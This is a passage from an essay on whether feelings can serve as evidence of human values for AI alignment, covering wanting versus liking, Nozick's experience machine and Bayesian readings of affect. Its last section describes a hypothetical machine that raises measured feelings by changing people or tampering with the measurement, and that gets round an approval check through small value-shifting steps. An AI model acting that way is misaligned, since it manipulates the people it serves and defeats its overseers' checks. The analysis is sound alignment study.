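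Even a perfect reading of feelings would mix what a person wants with what they expect. Someone who feels −8.1 about an invitation may dislike invitations, or may be indifferent to them but expect a snake to follow. To find the reward of the invitation itself, a machine would have to know what the person believes will follow and subtract its discounted value. If the person expects the snake, this gives −8.1 − 0.9 × (−9) = 0.

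The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2018 that valence is a common currency in which the brain compares options that otherwise have little in common. He cites studies in which paracetamol dulled grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, and others in which people found a moderate pain pleasant because they had expected a worse one. Carruthers thinks that valence *represents* value, much as an infant can see that a screen holds roughly thirty dots without having the concept of thirty. Worley, in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, accepts much of the evidence but objects that this explains something simple, valence, by something more complicated and obscure. Worley's alternative is that the brain constructs values out of valence. Many control systems in the brain each respond to a situation, and a person prefers x to y when

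A(v₁(x), …, vₙ(x)) > A(v₁(y), …, vₙ(y))

where vᵢ is the valence that one system gives to the situation as the person perceives it, and A combines them into a total. Worley calls the argument for this a sketch, and notes that the formula gives preferences at one moment, not lasting or ideal ones.

A stronger version appears in *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, which holds that values began as rules of thumb for improving how people feel in the long run. In support, it offers to bet $2,000 against $1 that anyone being waterboarded would want it to stop within three minutes. The bet is safe, but it shows only that agony matters to everyone, not that it is the only thing that matters. The argument about origins is also weak, because the same essay says that evolution did not make people pursue reproduction as such, although reproduction shaped them. By the same reasoning, values that arose because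 they improved people's feelings need not be about feelings.

*Shard theory*, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed, distinguishes what causes a value from what the person values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose reward system responds to a friend's smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and these come to have a lasting influence on the person's decisions. Reward produced this influence, but the person now cares about the friend. To identify someone's values, a machine with a complete record of their feelings would therefore also need information about how their brain had learned from those feelings.

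*The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton, 2014) points to research suggesting that the affective system is a flexible learning system, which challenges those philosophers and psychologists who distrust feelings as crude, automatic reactions. If the system does learn flexibly, a feeling can contain more information than the person could put into words. For example, an experienced nurse may rightly feel uneasy about a patient whose readings are all normal. This is a good reason to take feelings seriously, but they can also be wrong, so it fits best with treating them as evidence.

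### Feelings as evidence about oneself

People often say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and were disappointed. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such remarks literally. They argue that people have beliefs about their own values, that these beliefs may be mistaken, and that people revise them when they feel reward, just as they revise other beliefs when they see new evidence.

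Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The diner enjoys it and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone explains that escamoles are ant larvae, and the diner feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Someone else says the dish is very healthy, which raises the diner's opinion without any new feeling, because the diner already believes health is valuable. Finally, the diner reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, and partly discounts the disgust.

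The last step follows from probability. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that eating larvae goes against their values and, independently, a 50 percent chance that they have the built-in aversion. Suppose also that either would certainly cause disgust and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is then 0.6, and feeling it raises the chance that eating larvae goes against their values to 0.2/0.6, or 33 percent. If the diner then learns that they have the aversion, that chance falls back to 20 percent, because they would have felt disgusted anyway.

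Treating feelings as evidence of values allows a feeling to be misleading, which is hard to make sense of if feelings are values. However, somebody has to decide that an aversion to insects is not itself a value, though a liking for sweetness is just as innate and few people would discount it for that reason. Wentworth and Lorell say that by values they mean some structure in the mind, not what people say they prefer, what they choose, or the pleasure of the moment. Nobody has a separate measurement of that structure that could be used to check feelings, the way we can use boiling water to check a thermometer.

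### Wanting without liking

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1989, Kent Berridge, who later helped run the salt-lever experiment, reported with two colleagues that rats with almost no dopamine left in parts of their brains still licked their lips normally at sugar, even though they would have starved without tube feeding. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein showed that electrically stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly without making them react as though the food tasted any better. Berridge concluded that the brain has partly separate systems for *wanting* something and for *liking* it.

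Richard Lamb and colleagues reported in 1991 that former heroin users would press a lever thousands of times for a dose of morphine too small for them to notice any effect, but did not keep working for a placebo. They would appear to value the injection if a machine measured how hard they worked, but not if it measured their enjoyment.

"Affect" could therefore refer to at least two signals, wanting and liking, and an observer has to choose between them. The dopamine responses that followed monkeys' choices between gambles are probably closer to wanting. Sotala chooses liking, arguing that wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

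Choosing between wanting and liking as evidence of a person's values looks harder in other cases than in addiction. A parent who gets up at four in the morning to feed a baby wants to do it but may not like any part of it. One critic of Wentworth (2025), in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, describes delivering groceries to a sick friend as a value they fully endorse, although they find the thought of doing it mostly annoying. A machine that counted only liking might take the baby away from the parent. Often the parent does like something else, such as the thought of a healthy child, but the machine would then have to work out which thought the feeling belongs to.

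Liking does not always show what an addicted person values either, because many drug users enjoy the drug and also want to give it up. Sotala represents the wish to give up as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a user, but admits that the theory does not fully explain such conflicts. Comparing the strength of the two feelings is a poor way for the machine to choose which one to serve, because the craving may be strongest when the person most needs help resisting it.

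### Caring about what one will never feel

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Once connected, they would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

Some of that reluctance may be a preference for whatever life one already has. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were *already* connected to such a machine, and to say whether they would leave. 46 percent chose to stay when he said nothing about their real lives, 87 percent when he said they were really prisoners, and half when he said they were really rich artists. Nearly everybody would leave, even for prison, if people cared only about contact with reality, and more should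 have left to be rich artists if they cared only about pleasant experiences. The answers suggest mixed motives, although an imaginary choice is weak evidence of what anyone would do.

A man who buys life insurance doesn't expect to enjoy the payment. Someone who promises a dying friend that they will burn her letters may keep the promise even though she can never find out. These cases are a problem for Worley's formula if we apply it to situations as people experience them. The man will perceive nothing after his death, so the formula would assign the same value to a future in which his children are poor and one in which they are comfortable.

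The best reply is to look at how people feel when they *think about* an outcome, instead of how they would feel in it.

| Outcome | Feeling while living through it | Feeling when thinking about it now |
|---|---|---|
| A life in Nozick's machine | Very pleasant | Often repellent |
| Children well provided for after one's death | None | Comforting |
| A partner's affair that one never discovers | Pleasant | Painful |

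Wentworth's view is roughly that human values show in the "yumminess" or yearning that people feel when they imagine something. When a critic asked whether values were those feelings or the things in the world that trigger them, Wentworth replied that, loosely speaking, values were the things in the world, and "definitely not the feelings themselves".

This answers Nozick, but it gives feelings a smaller role. The content of the value now comes from the thought, and the feeling only marks it as good or bad. The machine must also choose between conflicting feelings. A 1992 Canadian study by Sandi Wiggins and colleagues followed people in a testing programme for Huntington disease. A year later, people who had learned that their risk was higher or lower were both less depressed than people whose risk estimate had not changed, either because they had declined the test or because it had given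 no clear answer.

If the woman who keeps waiting wanted only to feel well, this would be a reason to encourage her cautiously, since the people in the study had volunteered for the programme. But she may want to keep hoping for its own sake, or may not want to live as someone who knows. Even if the machine could measure both her present dread and her likely feelings next year, it could not learn from those measurements which of the two should guide it.

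### Values learned from other people

Once people have enough food and warmth, much of what they value depends on culture rather than innate rewards. Mature values such as fairness, honour or the good of a country may consist largely of concepts that people learn through language. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a critic describes a twelve-year-old who has learned from celebrities and older girls that a certain style of clothes is wonderful. She would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them. Wentworth replies that the style is part of her values once it triggers the feeling by itself, but not if what she really feels is a wish to be liked.

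This shows that culture and affect are compatible, since language can supply a concept and feeling can attach to it. But it also weakens the case for finding people's values by studying the brain's innate rewards. A machine would probably learn more about what the girl values by reading what teenagers write about clothes than by studying her hypothalamus.

The genome cannot point to a person's concept of a promise or of fairness. It may not need to, because evolution could attach learning to the systems that regulate the body, which existed long before the cortex. A baby who is warm and fed when her parents are near could come to love them without any gene that describes parents. This plausibly explains how family affection begins, but it explains much less about why an adult would keep a promise to someone who has died.

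Feelings that spread through language can also fail to reflect people's values. If a party's supporters constantly hear two policies mentioned together, they may warm to the second only because they already liked the first. A perfect measurement of their emotions would detect a genuine positive feeling about the second policy, but many of them would disown that feeling if they knew where it came from.

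In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to any single measure of value. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, which they express in concepts much richer than good and bad, and that some values have no common scale. Suppose two people feel equally bad about a job offer, one because the work is dishonest and the other because it is dull. More interesting duties might win over the second person but not the first. If Carruthers is right, the brain can use valence to compare options even when the values involved have no common scale. But people's ability to choose this way doesn't show that valence captures everything that mattered to them.

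Others would look for values beyond the brain. The body kills early cancers, keeps blood pressure within limits and supports a pregnancy, mostly without producing any feeling when it succeeds or fails. One could say that the body has interests, or even values, that the brain does not represent, and that a machine should serve them too. For example, a person with anorexia may want to go without food while her heart is failing from the lack of it, and a good doctor would still treat her heart.

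These facts are relevant to her welfare, and a machine that looked only at her feelings would miss them, but it is less clear that they are her values. A terminally ill patient's body may keep resisting the disease after the patient has refused further treatment, and doctors normally respect the refusal. If every biological function were a value, people who use contraception would be acting against their own values. It seems better to treat the state of the body as information about what will happen to someone, and to ask separately how much that outcome matters to them.

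### Feelings that people disown

Many gay men have felt both attraction to other men and shame about it. Wentworth counts the attraction as part of such a man's values and the shame as the result of what his society told him to value. Most people today would agree, but they could not reach that conclusion from even a perfect measurement of his feelings, because both are strong and neither is under his control. If the twelve-year-old's taste in clothes became her own once she felt it, then his shame could be said to have become his own in the same way.

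Another participant in the same discussion asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals. Wentworth answered that the sadist has practical reasons to refrain, since other people would object, but that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. Someone who treats feelings as evidence could avoid this conclusion by discounting the sadist's pleasure as an urge, like the disgust at ant larvae. But the sadist could discount any pity he felt in the same way.

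People also correct the size of their feelings. William Desvousges and colleagues reported in 1993 that separate groups would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A common explanation is that they responded to the image of a single dying bird. If people's feelings were their values, saving another 198,000 birds would be worth about $8 to them. Most people who saw the three figures together would probably see a mistake.

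Defenders of a close link can reply that reflection works through feelings too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose view Sotala adopts, says that people with conflicting intuitions think about each side in turn until one feels right. On this account, someone who disowns a feeling is checking it against other feelings. That may well be true, but it makes a reading of someone's feelings today less useful. Sotala notes that the order in which a person thinks about several dilemmas could determine what they end up believing. A machine with perfect access to someone's feelings might therefore predict several different outcomes of reflection and still have no way to tell which one the person ought to reach.

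### Why use feelings as the guide?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a machine must make normative assumptions to infer what people want from their behaviour. A machine that serves people's feelings also makes a normative assumption. Worley prefers valence partly because using it "requires solving problems in neuroscience rather than philosophy". Neuroscience experiments could show what valence is and how it affects behaviour, but not that a machine should promote it.

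For Wentworth and Lorell, reward is what allows people to get from facts to values. Their proposal amounts to the formula

P(value | feeling) ∝ P(feeling | value) × P(value)

The first factor on the right is a signal model, and like a decoder, it needs examples in which someone has already decided what the person valued. People can use the formula to reason from feelings once they have accepted them as evidence, but they have to make that decision without it.

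Railton thinks that philosophers exaggerate the gulf between facts and values. He told the Future of Life Institute in *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020) that nobody can prove from nothing that they have knowledge, since every proof takes some knowledge for granted. Scientists instead rely on methods of criticism that have worked well, and he suggests doing the same in ethics. Using affect as a guide to values still requires an assumption, but so does every other guide, so the fair test is whether affect's assumption is better or worse than the others.

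| Guide | What it suggests doing for her | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Her choices | Leave her alone | Treats mistakes as wishes |
| Her present feelings | Keep her away from the subject | Takes over her false belief |
| Her likely later feelings | Encourage the test if it would leave her happier | Would also favour Nozick's machine |
| Her considered judgement | Explain the true odds and ask her again | May depend on how one asks |
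| The norms of the clinic | Inform her and let her decide | The norms themselves may be bad |

The last of these is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. They would have AI systems follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy anyone's preferences directly. This avoids having to find out everything a person values, though somebody still has to judge whether the agreed standards are good. Railton would give a machine more room for judgement. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he imagines an elderly patient who asks a robotic carer to hide a worrying symptom from the doctor. He hopes the carer would consider whether this preference served the patient's interests.

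In some cases, feelings are clearly better evidence of a person's values than the alternatives. Babies and people with advanced dementia cannot give a considered judgement, but they can be in pain, and few normative assumptions are safer than the assumption that pain is bad for them. Feelings can also show that a choice is going badly. If a man insists that he loves his career in law but dreads every morning, his dread is a reason to ask him again whether he loves it.

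Where people can think and answer for themselves, their considered judgement seems a better guide to their values than their feelings. We usually let people overrule a feeling once they learn where it came from, as the diner did with the disgust, but we seldom let a feeling overrule a judgement they still hold after taking that feeling into account. Favouring considered judgement is also a normative assumption, and someone who believed that feelings were values would reject it. But it fits how most people treat themselves and one another, and feelings can still be useful evidence.

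### When a machine acts on the reading

The machine described so far only measures feelings. A machine that tried to raise the measured feelings could improve the person's circumstances, change the person or interfere with the measurement. Its designers would have intended only the first, which will often take the most resources.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. It also gave her erotic sensations, and at worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. Several times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, and each time she soon demanded it back. A machine designed to maximise her wanting, or perhaps her pleasure, would have left the device switched on.

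Wentworth compares future ways of rewriting the mind to heroin. People usually want to avoid having their values overwritten, but once it has happened, their new values give them no particular reason to undo it. This would make changing people's values a useful shortcut for a machine, because the person it has changed may not complain. But many drug users want to stop, which fits badly with the claim that people have no particular reason to undo the change.

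Using feelings only as evidence of what a person values removes a machine's most obvious incentive to manipulate them. If its goal is to serve her values, it gains nothing by faking the evidence. Pleasure caused by an electrode or a pill is weak evidence of her values, because it would have occurred whatever she valued.

However, this depends on the machine having an accurate model of the errors in its evidence. Suppose it compares 1,000 actions whose true worth to her follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its estimates contain independent errors from the same distribution. On average, the action with the highest estimate will have an estimated worth of about 4.6 but a true worth of about 2.3, because choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose worth has been overestimated. If the machine's model includes the size of the errors, it can correct for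 this by halving every estimate.

Now suppose that ten of the actions work by changing her feelings directly, and that the errors in the machine's estimates for those ten are ten times as large. The machine will nearly always choose one of them. Its choice will appear to be worth about 15 but really be worth about 0.2. If it can identify which estimates are unreliable, it can ignore nearly all of the apparent benefit of those actions. If it goes on halving every estimate, it will still estimate the benefit at more than 7 and go ahead. The numbers are invented, but the problem gets worse the more such actions the machine can find.

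As a further safeguard, Sotala proposes that the machine check whether the person, judging by their existing values, would approve of its plans. Most people would reject a plan to rewrite their brains for pleasure, so the machine would not carry it out. But Sotala also suggests that, with the person's approval, the machine might nudge them towards whichever values would be easiest to satisfy.

Small steps could defeat this safeguard. Someone who loves climbing mountains might agree to an easier route, then to a gentle walk, and eventually to films about mountains, and be content with a life they would have refused at the start. At each later step, the machine would be asking a person whose values it had already changed. It could instead check every change against the climber's original values, but that rule might also stop it from helping the woman at risk of Huntington disease to dread her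 result less, if she now values not knowing.
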